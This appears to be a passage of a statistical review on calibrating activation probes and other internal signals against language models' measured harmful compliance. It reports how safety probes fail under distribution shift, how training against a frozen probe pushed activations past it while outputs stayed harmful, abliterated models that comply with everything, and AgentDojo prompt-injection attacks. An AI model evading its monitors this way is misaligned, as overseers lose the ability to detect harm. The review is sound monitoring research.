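A model that strongly prefers one letter would almost never produce the other, so ordinary sampling would give too few cases to estimate both constants. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore inserted each letter into the transcript themselves and sampled the action that followed. The model acted harmfully in 71 of 2,520 responses after the refusing letter and in 2,483 of 2,520 after the harmful one. A logistic regression that also adjusted for the wording and the order of the options put *q*₀ at 0.034 and *q*₁ at 0.981. The formula then becomes

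P(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × *w*.

A conflict with a 30% chance of the harmful letter should therefore end in harmful action about 32% of the time. The researchers compared these predictions with 30 further responses per conflict, with the letter sampled from the model's own probabilities. The observed rates were close to the line. Of these rates, 62 were near 0 and 135 near 1, so fewer than a quarter of the conflicts tested the middle of the range.

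They also measured log loss on conflicts left out of the fit. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the fit gave to the actual outcome, averaged over responses, so lower is better. The two constants lowered it by 0.592 compared with guessing the same probability for every response. About half the responses were harmful after the inserted letters, so that guess has a log loss of about 0.69, and the two constants removed about 85% of it. Letting the constants vary with the type of goal, the type of harm and the value of *d* lowered the loss by only a further 0.013.

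The experiment's design explains much of this near-perfect agreement. In the 30 test responses, the letter is a random draw with probability *w*, and it stays in the transcript when the model acts. The study therefore mainly shows that this model nearly always acts in line with a letter already in its transcript. It doesn't establish whether *w* predicts what the model does when it never has to pick a letter, and the same researchers' tests with longer scenarios suggest that *w* predicts this much less well.

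### A probe fitted to a model's own refusals

Gao tests a probe on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The probe uses hidden activations from one of the model's middle layers, before the reply begins, to predict whether the model will refuse a request. The comparator uses only the text, but it is strong because it combines word features with three forecasts by a larger Qwen model.

On 762 requests that were not in the training data, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.942 and the comparator 0.907. With thresholds set on separate data to keep false alarms under 5%, the probe caught 71% of the refusals and the comparator 62%. With a 10% limit, they caught 77% and 74%. The activations therefore added information, mostly at the stricter threshold. Combining the probe with the comparator gave almost the same AUROC as the probe alone.

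This result covers one small model, and the probe predicts refusal, so its AUROC may not be as high for harmful compliance. Gao tested rankings and thresholds but did not check whether the probe's scores work as probabilities, a check that anchoring would also need.

Production probes usually have a different target. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes defenses for deployed models, trains linear probes to detect harmful content as the model writes its reply. The probe scores each token from the activations of one or more layers, and the system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word cannot trigger it.

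Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful reply often opens with harmless sentences. Treating every token in those sentences as a harmful example would teach the probe to flag harmless text. The training method therefore gives each token a weight that grows exponentially with its averaged score. Tokens with clearly negative scores have little effect on training, and the probe learns mainly from the passages where it already detects harm.

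Such a probe measures whether an exchange contains harm, and its score usually rises only after the model has begun to comply. It can stop a bad reply, but it can't replace the anchored indicator's reading, which needs little compute because it comes before the reply. A developer could still fit the probe's scores to graded behavior with the same steps, but the result would be more a faster way to grade replies than a forecast of them.

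### New kinds of request

A fit can fail on a new set of requests in two ways. The signal may rank them less accurately, or it may rank them as well as before while all its readings shift up or down, so the old constants give the wrong probabilities.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give the starkest example of failure. They trained probes on seven models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but recognised only between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections. A simple classifier based on word counts did almost as well on the familiar collections, usually with more than 95% accuracy.

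Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless and keep the rest of the sentence, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. After GPT-4o rephrased those versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. They had learned the typical phrasing and vocabulary of harmful prompts much more than the harm itself.

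Other probes have done better on unfamiliar data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained its probes on synthetic conversations and reports an average AUROC above 0.91 on real-world ones. Some of the difference may come from the measure. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which drops when all the readings shift, while AUROC does not. The two measures differed widely in *Linear Probes Transfer*, where a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, although the probes' AUROC on OR-Bench was still 0.67 to 0.84. That AUROC was also lower than on XSTest, so the new prompts both shifted the readings and weakened the ranking.

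These three studies label requests rather than the model's responses, but the same faults would distort an anchored curve. Suppose alarming words alone raise a reading in model A from −1 to +1. The curve's prediction then falls from 62% to 7.6%, even if the words don't make the model more likely to refuse.

A fit can fail even within a single benchmark. Gao tested a probe on an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B in AgentDojo, where an attacker hides instructions in the output of the agent's tools. The probe used the activations just before the agent's next step to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instructions. Gao set a threshold on 100 cases to give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate on similar cases would stay below 10%. Each case included up to ten attempts and counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered the probe. On 75 test cases, which gave the agent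 different tasks, the probe raised false alarms in 14, or 18.7%. A count that high would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the two sets of cases had been alike.

The comparator that used only the text had a false-alarm rate of 20.0% in the same test, so hidden activations were not the cause of the false alarms. A high AUROC also did not mean that a threshold would detect attacks. With activations averaged over the whole input, the AUROC across single attempts was 0.92, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms caught none of the 38 successful attacks.

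Setting a threshold with this kind of guarantee also requires a minimum amount of data. If a researcher places the threshold at the highest of *n* independent harmless readings, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 59. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 such readings, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold.

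The format of a request matters as well as its subject. Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of their conflicts in short fictional scenarios and again asked for a letter. The score difference *d* in the scenarios followed the one from the short prompts along a line:

*d* in the scenario ≈ −7.53 + 1.10 × *d* in the short prompt.

The slope is close to 1, so the scenarios mainly shifted the model toward refusal by a large, constant amount. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 5 in the short prompt means a 99% chance of the harmful letter, but the line maps it to about −2 in the scenarios, or a 12% chance. In the logistic fit, the scenarios changed *a* greatly but *b* very little. They only partly preserved the order of the conflicts, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

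The response format also changed the model's behavior. When the model answered the same scenarios with a letter, the harmful letter had an average probability of 37.5%. Its responses were harmful 47.8% of the time when it described its next step in its own words, and 73.8% of the time when it had to call one of five tools. In a simulated mailbox where it had to find the relevant facts itself, only 2.8% of runs ended in harmful action, mostly because 84% ended with neither the harmful act nor a clear refusal. A curve fitted to one of these formats would be badly wrong for the others.

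### Further training

Changing the model can also spoil a fit. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested them, unchanged, on updated versions. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the tests. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most.

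*Linear Probes Transfer* found smaller losses. On XSTest, the AUROC of probes from four base models changed by −0.011 to +0.027 when the probes were applied to chat and reasoning models trained from those bases. The choice of layer may explain some of the difference, since Duan included six fixed depths and *Linear Probes Transfer* used the layer that worked best on the training prompts. Even where the probes still ranked prompts well, their scores shifted. At the same threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

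Duan restored the probe without new labels in all 111 tests that needed a repair by realigning the updated model's activations with the old ones. But Duan's labels describe the prompts, so the repair restores the reading *z* and not its relation to behavior. The probes that held up best were trained to separate XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, and they stayed fairly stable even though some of the fine-tuning was meant to change refusals. If behavior changes while the signal stays stable, the old constants give wrong probabilities, and the change can't be detected from the readings. In the extreme case, Messenger's abliterated Gemma model complied with everything, although its internal separation was almost the same.

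Training against the probe itself is even riskier. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that training against a frozen probe moved the activations past its fixed boundary while the outputs stayed largely harmful. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, harmful compliance fell substantially, and a newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations.

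### When to refit

Researchers should refit the curve after any fine-tuning, even if the probe's AUROC does not drop, because AUROC on labelled prompts does not measure how often the model complies. They should also refit it when the model gets tools, or when the source of requests, the prompt format, the sampling settings or the definition of harm changes. Quantization is less likely to require a new fit, but Duan tested only whether probes still recognised types of prompt, so researchers should check a quantized model's behavior too.

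Evaluators can check the curve by grading the model's responses to a fresh sample of requests and comparing the number of harmful ones with the number the curve predicts. If the fitted probabilities for 200 requests average 10%, the curve predicts about 20 harmful responses, and chance alone would rarely put the count below 12 or above 28. A count of 35 would mean the curve no longer fits.

The test results also determine how much to redo. If the signal still ranks the requests well but the calibration curve is too high or too low throughout, researchers can keep *b*ₘ and re-estimate only *a*ₘ, which takes fewer graded responses than a full fit. If the curve has the wrong slope, they have to re-estimate both constants. A clear drop in AUROC suggests a problem with the signal, and they have to realign or retrain the probe before fitting the curve again.

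## What can be compared across models after the fit

For each model, the fit gives an AUROC, a fitted curve and an anchored average, which researchers could plot from one release to the next. The anchored average is the average of the fitted probabilities, and it estimates how often the model complies over a whole set of requests.

One of these results can rise while another falls. Suppose a developer switches from model A in the table of logistic curves to model B, and each model's readings are normally distributed over the same requests.

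| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | *a* = −1, *b* = −1.5 | *a* = −3, *b* = −0.5 |
| AUROC | about 0.81 | about 0.64 |
| Fitted probability at the average reading | 27% | 4.7% |
| Anchored average | about 33% | about 5% |

The AUROC falls, so the signal predicts less well which requests the new model will comply with, yet harmful compliance drops from a third of responses to a twentieth. A chart of AUROC by release would therefore track the quality of the indicator rather than the safety of the models. A trend in the curve would show a change in how readings relate to behavior. If the curve drops, newer models comply less often at the same reading, and if it flattens, their behavior varies less with the signal. Of these three measures, only the anchored average would track the amount of harm across releases.

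### Why the anchored average repeats the measured rate

On the requests used for fitting, the anchored average has to equal the measured compliance rate. A logistic fit chooses *a* and *b* to maximize the log-likelihood,

*L* = Σ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)],

where *p*ᵢ = *s*(*a* + *b* × *z*ᵢ) is the fitted probability for response *i*. When *a* increases slightly, *p*ᵢ rises at the rate *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), so each response changes *L* at the rate

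*y*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) − (1 − *y*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ.

At the maximum, the derivative of *L* with respect to *a* is zero, so the differences *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ add up to zero and Σ *p*ᵢ = Σ *y*ᵢ.

If 50 of 500 responses are harmful, the 500 fitted probabilities add up to 50 and average 10%, no matter how good the signal is. If random numbers replaced the readings, the slope would be near zero and every request would get a probability near 10%. An excellent signal might give 80% for a few requests and 1% for most, and still average 10%. A chart of anchored averages for ten models, calculated on the fitting requests, therefore shows only their measured compliance rates.

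The result holds for any logistic fit with an unpenalized intercept, whether or not the slope is penalized. If the intercept is penalized, the result holds only approximately. Isotonic regression has the same property, because averaging neighboring groups of equal size leaves their total unchanged.

### Where the signal adds information

A signal can add information about requests whose outcomes nobody has measured. A reading takes one forward pass, so researchers could grade responses to 500 requests and take readings for 50,000 more. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, analyze this kind of problem, in which a small labeled dataset and a large unlabeled one come from the same population and a model supplies predictions for both. For a compliance rate, the basic estimate is

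rate = average prediction on ungraded requests + (measured rate − average prediction) on graded requests.

The second term corrects predictions that are too high or too low on average. By the result above, it is exactly zero on the graded requests used for fitting, so it can't reveal an error there. Researchers should therefore calculate it on graded requests left out of the fit. Ji and colleagues do this by rotating the data, so that each part is used in turn for fitting and for correction.

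The gain in precision depends on how much the signal lowers the Brier score. With a very large ungraded set, the variance of the estimate is roughly the Brier score divided by the number of graded responses, if these are independent. Without the signal, the variance is the Brier score of a constant guess divided by the same number. In the earlier example, where a model complied in 10% of responses, the constant guess scored 0.09 and the fitted curve 0.08. The ratio of these scores is 1.125, so 500 graded responses with the signal would be as informative as about 560 without it, which saves grading only about 60 responses. With a curve that scored 0.045, the same 500 would be as informative as 1,000.

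Ji and colleagues show that in large samples their method is at least as precise as using the labeled cases alone, even when the predictions are poor. But this assumes that the graded and ungraded requests come from the same population. Grading ordinary chemistry questions while taking readings for questions about nerve agents would violate that assumption, and taking more readings would not fix the problem.

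The signal can also show how risk is spread over requests. Suppose models C and D both comply in 10% of responses. C complies 10% of the time with every request, while D complies half the time with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. A developer could remove all of D's harmful compliance by blocking that fifth, but blocking any fifth of C's requests would remove only a fifth of the harm. A good signal would give D's requests very different fitted probabilities. Similar probabilities are ambiguous, because an uninformative signal would give every request about 10% in both models even though only C's risk is even. Grading several responses per request can distinguish the two cases, because D's harmful responses would cluster on the same requests and C's would not.

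### How the mix of requests changes AUROC and alarms

An AUROC belongs to a signal and a set of requests together. If readings follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation among harmful responses and among all others, and the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92, and a separation of 1 gives 0.76.

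The same model with the same fitted curve can have different AUROCs on different sets of requests. Suppose the readings for requests the model complied with and those it refused are normally distributed with equal variance. The size of the logistic slope then equals the gap between the two groups' averages divided by that variance. With a slope of −1, requests that range from mild to blatant might give a standard deviation of 2 within each group, so the averages are 4 units, or 2 standard deviations, apart and the AUROC is 0.92. Requests of about equal severity might give a standard deviation of 1, so the averages are 1 unit, or 1 standard deviation, apart and the AUROC is 0.76. A given reading corresponds to the same probability of harmful compliance in both cases.

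Giving every model the same requests does not make their AUROCs fully comparable. An older model may comply with many kinds of harmful request and its successor with only a few borderline ones, so each AUROC measures how well the indicator separates a different mix of harmful responses from the rest. The newer model's AUROC is also less certain because it is based on fewer harmful responses. With 10 harmful responses among 500, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.17.

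The share of alarms that are correct depends even more strongly on the base rate, the share of all responses that are harmful. This is true even for a threshold that catches 80% of harmful responses and has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Per 10,000 responses | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,000 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged | 1,600 | 80 |
| Not harmful | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Not harmful but flagged | 400 | 495 |
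| Share of alarms that are right | 80% | 14% |

Detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both columns. Making a model twenty times safer could therefore turn the alarms from mostly right to mostly wrong, even though the signal detects harm as well as before.

The fitted curve can also depend on the mix of requests. It stays the same if the new requests differ from the old ones only in their readings, as in the example with mild and blatant requests. But if the base rate of harmful compliance falls from 20% to 1% while the distribution of readings within each group stays the same, the correct intercept falls by about 3.2. Keeping the old intercept would make the predicted odds of harmful compliance about 25 times too high.

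### Prediction within models and between models

An anchored curve describes how signal and behavior vary together across requests to one model (the within-model relation). Using the curve to judge a model whose behavior nobody has measured also requires knowing how average signal and average behavior vary together across models (the between-model relation).

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often want to replace a slow outcome, such as survival, with a faster one, known as a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition, under which a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Its central condition is that the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome once the surrogate is known. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998),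 in *Criteria for the validation of surrogate endpoints in randomized experiments*, extended this work to binary and normally distributed outcomes.

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, classify the 1998 method as a single-trial method. A single trial contains many patients but usually only one comparison of treatments, so it can't show whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. A method from 2000 combined several trials and measured the association in individual patients separately from the association between treatment effects across trials. Weir and Taylor also quote British guidance that patient-level association alone is not sufficient evidence for a surrogate.

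In breast cancer, a measure that predicts patients' outcomes can still be a poor guide to a treatment's effect on those outcomes. After drug treatment, some patients have no invasive tumor left when surgeons operate, which is called a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reviews an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later events, such as recurrence or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But a treatment's effect on the complete-response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on event-free survival (95% interval 0% to 25%).

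Some surrogates do work at both levels, so researchers have to measure the relation between levels for each one. In eight trials of treatment after surgery for another group of breast cancer patients, survival without recurrence predicted overall survival well in individuals. Treatment effects on survival without recurrence also explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate that predicts well for patients can predict badly for treatments. Each reason has a counterpart in language models if we treat requests as the patients and changes to a model as the treatments.

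- Patients with early-stage tumors tend to do well on both the surrogate and survival, which makes the two correlate even if treatment affects them independently. In a language model, blatant wording can raise the harm reading and also trigger refusals. That doesn't mean further training that raises the reading will also increase refusals.
- A treatment can affect survival without acting through the surrogate, for instance through toxic side effects. The edit that produced Messenger's abliterated Gemma likewise changed behavior without acting through the harm signal.
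- Doctors may give stronger follow-up treatment to patients with a poor surrogate result, which weakens the link between the first treatment's effects on the surrogate and on survival. A developer who blocks every request with a high reading would change the outcome in a similar way, since the blocked requests could no longer end in harmful compliance.

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still harm patients, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, add that a surrogate may stop being useful in a population with different characteristics.

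### Three models that reverse the relation

A hypothetical calculation shows the same reversal for an internal signal. A developer releases three models and measures each one's readings on the same set of harmful requests, in standard deviations from that model's average on harmless requests. The slope is −1 in all three models, so each additional standard deviation divides the odds of harmful compliance by about 2.7.

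| Model | Intercept *a* | Average reading | *a* − average reading | Compliance at the average reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Second | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Third | 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% |

Within each model, harmful compliance falls as the reading rises, but it more than doubles across the models even though the average reading rises from 0 to 1. The intercept rises by 1 with each release, and the higher readings offset only half of that rise. Ranking the models' safety by their readings alone would therefore reverse the correct order.

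The percentages in the table apply to a request with the average reading. A model's overall compliance rate differs slightly because the logistic curve bends. If the readings within each model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the overall rates are about 16%, 22% and 30%.

Anchoring gives the correct order here because the researchers measured each model's behavior and fitted its intercept. They can't infer a fourth model's intercept from those fits. Suppose the fourth model has an average reading of 1.5. The third model's curve would give a compliance rate of 18% at that reading, an apparent improvement. But if the intercept has risen to 1, the true rate is 38%. The researchers can distinguish these cases only by grading responses from the fourth model.

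### Trial-level surrogacy in language-model evaluation

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the medical distinction to products built on language models. A company may test a change, such as a new prompt, with an offline evaluation and want to release it without a live experiment. Schultzberg argues that this decision should depend on whether past changes that improved the evaluation score more also improved the live outcome more (trial-level surrogacy), and that agreement between the evaluation and human judges can't justify it. The paper does not cover internal signals, but its mathematics applies to an anchored indicator if the indicator replaces the evaluation score and harmful compliance replaces the live outcome.

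Schultzberg proves that surrogacy within units and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent. In one construction, every change affects the outcome only through the surrogate, as Prentice requires. Each change raises the surrogate by 1 or 2 points, but the outcome rises by 1 for half the changes and falls by 1 for the other half, because the surrogate's effect on the outcome differs between changes. The size of the surrogate's gain doesn't predict whether the outcome will rise or fall. In a second construction, Prentice's condition fails for every change, yet each change affects the surrogate and the outcome equally. A weak relation within each model therefore doesn't rule out a strong one between models, since noise in individual requests can average out.

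Pooling different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Schultzberg describes two classes of change, each with no correlation between the two effects and a variance of 1 for both. Both effects average −3 in one class and 3 in the other. The pooled squared correlation is 0.81, because most of the variation in the pooled data comes from the difference between the classes. Safety researchers could make the same mistake by pooling small older models with large newer ones. If the groups differ in both average reading and average compliance, the signal will appear to predict compliance, even if it is useless for comparing models within a group.

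Measurement errors can weaken or strengthen the apparent relation. In Schultzberg's running example, the true squared correlation is 0.60, but sampling noise in both effects would reduce the observed one to 0.24. In a simulation with the same true value, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the average estimate to 0.86, even after the correction for noise. Correlated errors can arise when researchers compute both effects from overlapping data. Measuring average readings on one random half of the requests and compliance on the other half would reduce this risk.

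The one application to real data uses 183 experiments with news headlines. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The corrected squared correlation between the two was only 0.023. A rule that allowed a 10% risk of releasing a change with no benefit would have required the evaluation score to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to a live test. The weak relation is not very surprising, since a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. Measurement noise was too small to explain it, so the result shows that a precise score can be nearly useless for predicting the outcome that matters.

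The number of models is a harder limit for anchoring. Schultzberg's simulations use 100 to 400 past changes, and with 100, a fitted rule exceeded its 5% error target in a fifth of the runs. A safety researcher may have five or ten comparable models. A correlation has to exceed 0.88 with five models, or 0.63 with ten, to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Grading more responses measures each model more precisely but doesn't increase the number of models.

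### What other models' behavior already predicts

An indicator could fit a model's behavior well simply because most models refuse the same requests. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) provide a way to measure this overlap. They tested nine language models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, on nine evaluations of behavior such as giving in to pressure and misusing tools. Each evaluation has several conditions. For example, one measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one, with each school or university subject as a condition.

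Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's rates from the average of the other models' rates. On held-out conditions, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.53. When they asked the model to predict its own behavior from a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04, and it rose to 0.24 when they gave the model the exact test items. The average of other models worked best for a test of whether models exploit a faulty scoring scheme, with a correlation of 0.89, but failed for forbidden actions by a simulated airline agent, where the correlation was −0.09.

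They also estimated how much of the measurable variation belongs to the individual model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation with the other models' average and *c* is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured rates. If *r* is 0.67 and *c* is 0.90, the share is 45%. Their estimates ranged from about 4% for factual knowledge to about 97% for the airline agent's forbidden actions. The share depends on which models are in the pool, and Blandfort and Pawar use it to rank evaluations rather than as an exact amount.

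The same comparison would work for an anchored indicator, although Blandfort and Pawar tested no internal signals. With the same requests for every model, researchers can calculate *h*, the log odds that the other models comply with a given request, and add it to the fit:

P(*y* = 1) = *s*(*a* + *b* × *z* + *c* × *h*),

where *c* is now a third fitted constant. If *b* falls close to zero, the signal mainly identifies requests that models in general refuse. If *b* stays clearly negative and the new fit predicts held-out responses better than a fit with *h* alone, the signal adds something about this model. The other models should not include close variants of the tested one, which would share many of its peculiarities. Blandfort and Pawar excluded versions with the same weights for this reason.

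A signal that only matches this baseline can still save work, because calculating *h* for a new request requires graded responses from several other models, while reading the signal takes only one forward pass. Blandfort and Pawar treat the average as a tool for separating shared from individual behavior, not as a standard that every predictor must beat.

Their correlations also measure only whether a method ranks the conditions correctly within a model. A method could rank them perfectly and still predict rates that are all 20 percentage points too high. For a trend in overall harm, a more suitable baseline is to assume that each new model will comply as often as its predecessor. An indicator is useful for forecasting only if it predicts the new model's compliance rate more accurately than this baseline.

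### A minimum design for a comparable trend

Before seeing any results, researchers should decide which models to compare and whether to track AUROC, the curve or the anchored average.

1. **The same requests.** Researchers draw the requests at random from a larger pool and put them to every model under the same conditions. They can take readings for the rest of the pool to make the estimated rate more precise.
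2. **The same grader.** The definition of harmful compliance stays fixed, and people check the grader separately on each model. In Schultzberg's example, a true improvement of 2 percentage points looked like a decline of 0.25 points because the grader's sensitivity was 3 points lower for the new version.
3. **Held-out requests.** All reported results come from requests that researchers did not use to fit the curve or to choose the layer and probe. Blandfort and Pawar fixed their main claims and settings before they scored the test data, and three of the outcomes they had specified did not hold up.
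4. **Intervals.** Responses to the same request tend to be alike, so researchers should resample whole requests, with all their responses, and repeat the fit each time. Drawing the same requests for every model in each round also gives an interval for the difference between two models.
5. **A new fit at each release.** Each new model needs its own graded responses. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on survival without progression explained 98% of the variation in effects on overall survival in 10 trials, but only 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of later treatments can weaken such a relation.

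Developers may be tempted to drop the fifth requirement once the indicator has worked for several releases. Schultzberg simulated a company facing a similar decision. Beyond a certain point, larger gains on its evaluation stopped improving the real outcome. The company released high-scoring changes without testing them and tested only the doubtful ones, so almost none of its data reflected the problem. The share of released changes that had no benefit or were harmful reached 31%, although the release rule was supposed to keep it to at most 10%. Monitoring the doubtful changes detected the problem in 1.7% of the runs, compared with 96% when the company tested a random 40% of the high-scoring changes.

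The sample size limits which trends the design can detect. With one independent response to each of 1,000 requests, the difference between compliance rates of 10% and 7% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The margin is usually smaller when both models receive the same requests. A fall from 2% to 1.5% would be well within sampling error.

For the safest models, the design may give only an upper limit on the rate of harmful actions. Several of the frontier models that Blandfort and Pawar tested never took the harmful action in 24 conditions with 20 responses each. If those 480 responses were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but the data would contain no information about the slope. Researchers can plot that limit instead of a point in a chart of compliance rates, but they can't fit a curve to the model's responses.

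## What experiments on several models have found

Two 2026 studies, one by Messenger and one by Prosvirnin and colleagues, compared an internal measure with harmful compliance across several language models. Each study gave every model one internal score and one compliance rate, then tested whether models with higher scores complied with harmful requests less often. Neither study fitted the measure to each model. Research on fine-tuned versions of a model comes closer to anchoring, and one team fitted the signal separately for each model.

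### Separation and compliance in fourteen models

Messenger examined 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were ordinary instruction-tuned models, two were base models not trained to follow instructions, and five were variants with weakened refusal.

The internal score was the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Messenger computed it at layers between 40% and 80% of each model's depth and kept the largest value. For the behavioral score, each model replied once to each of 20 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A rule then checked the first 250 characters of each reply for refusal phrases. Some published rates, such as 57%, don't match a whole number of requests out of 20, which suggests that a partial answer counted as half.

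Across the 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.546 (*p* = 0.043). To get an approximate 95% interval, we can convert the correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes its sampling error roughly normal:

artanh(−0.546) ± 1.96 / √(14 − 3) = −0.613 ± 0.591.

Converting the ends of the interval back to correlations gives −0.83 and −0.02, so the data fit a very strong relation and almost no relation equally well. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.423 (*p* = 0.13). The interval is probably also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 14 models were independent, but five are versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

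A weak separation was also a bad sign, but a strong one was compatible with almost any rate of compliance. The five models with a separation below 1.5 complied with 75% to 95% of the requests. The other nine had separations from 3.3 to 8.4 and complied with 5% to 100%.

A developer who compares successive releases mostly needs to rank models with working safety training. Of the seven instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct is the exception, with a separation of 1.39 and 95% compliance. Among the other six, the correlation is only about 0.04. Six models are too few to rule out a real relation (the 95% interval runs from −0.80 to 0.82), but the result suggests that the overall correlation comes mostly from mixing different kinds of model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had the largest separation of all, 8.37, yet complied with 30% of the requests, while gemma-2-9b-it had a separation of 4.66 and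 complied with 5%.

The separation and compliance scores both have errors that could affect the correlation. Keeping the layer with the largest separation biases the separation score upward. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score of 8.37 is above the model's resampling interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The refusal rule may overstate compliance in the base models, because a base model often continues a prompt as if it were part of a document, and such text contains no refusal phrase even if it gives no help. The two base models have the lowest separations in the set, so this mistake would make the correlation look stronger.

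The clearest counterexample is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its separation was 5.45, close to the original model's 5.67, but it complied with 97% of the requests, compared with 57% for the original. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts was also largely unchanged. Messenger checked every layer between 20% and 90% of the depth and never found a separation below 4.01, so choosing a different layer would not have exposed the change. Anchoring would give this model the right average compliance rate, but only because it uses new graded replies from the model.

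### Safety words before the reply

Prosvirnin and colleagues used an internal measure they call SafetyAUC. It relies on the Jacobian lens, a tool for estimating which words a model's activations make available for its later output. They computed the score in five steps.

1. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the activations there would change the activations at the last layer. They averaged this estimate over 100 ordinary texts, which gave one matrix per layer.
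2. They ran a request through the model once and took the activations at the last token before the reply. They multiplied these by the layer's matrix and used the model's own output weights to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.
3. At each layer, they kept the 100 tokens with the highest scores.
4. They counted how many of these were on a fixed list of 170 safety words in English, Chinese and Russian, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot", and added up the counts over all layers.
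5. They did this for 313 forbidden requests and for 320 harmless ones with alarming vocabulary. SafetyAUC is the AUROC of these totals.

In Qwen3-8B, for example, the average total was 487 for forbidden requests and 50 for harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, which has more layers, the averages were 525 and 99.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful replies | Refusals, forbidden requests | Refusals, harmless requests |
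|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-SafeRL-4B | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0% | 0.9% |

Across the six models, the rank correlation between SafetyAUC and the rate of harmful replies is about −0.37, but significance at the 5% level would require about −0.89. Leaving out SafeRL, whose harm rate is disputed because of the grader, moves the correlation to −0.70, but with five models only a perfect rank correlation would be significant. The order of the top four models is mostly chance, since their scores differ by only 0.006 and their confidence intervals overlap.

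The ordinary linear correlation on the same six models is −0.93, but almost all of it comes from the abliterated model, which is far from the others on both measures. Without that model, the correlation weakens to −0.27. A study that includes one model with badly damaged safety can therefore find a strong correlation and still have little evidence that the measure can rank the other models.

Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B have practically identical SafetyAUC scores but differ in how often they give harmful replies. The published rates correspond to 21 harmful replies from Qwen and 7 from Gemma. The difference is 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 points if we treat the two sets of replies as independent. Gemma also refused more of the harmless requests, and Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that it is tuned to refuse more readily and Qwen to be more helpful.

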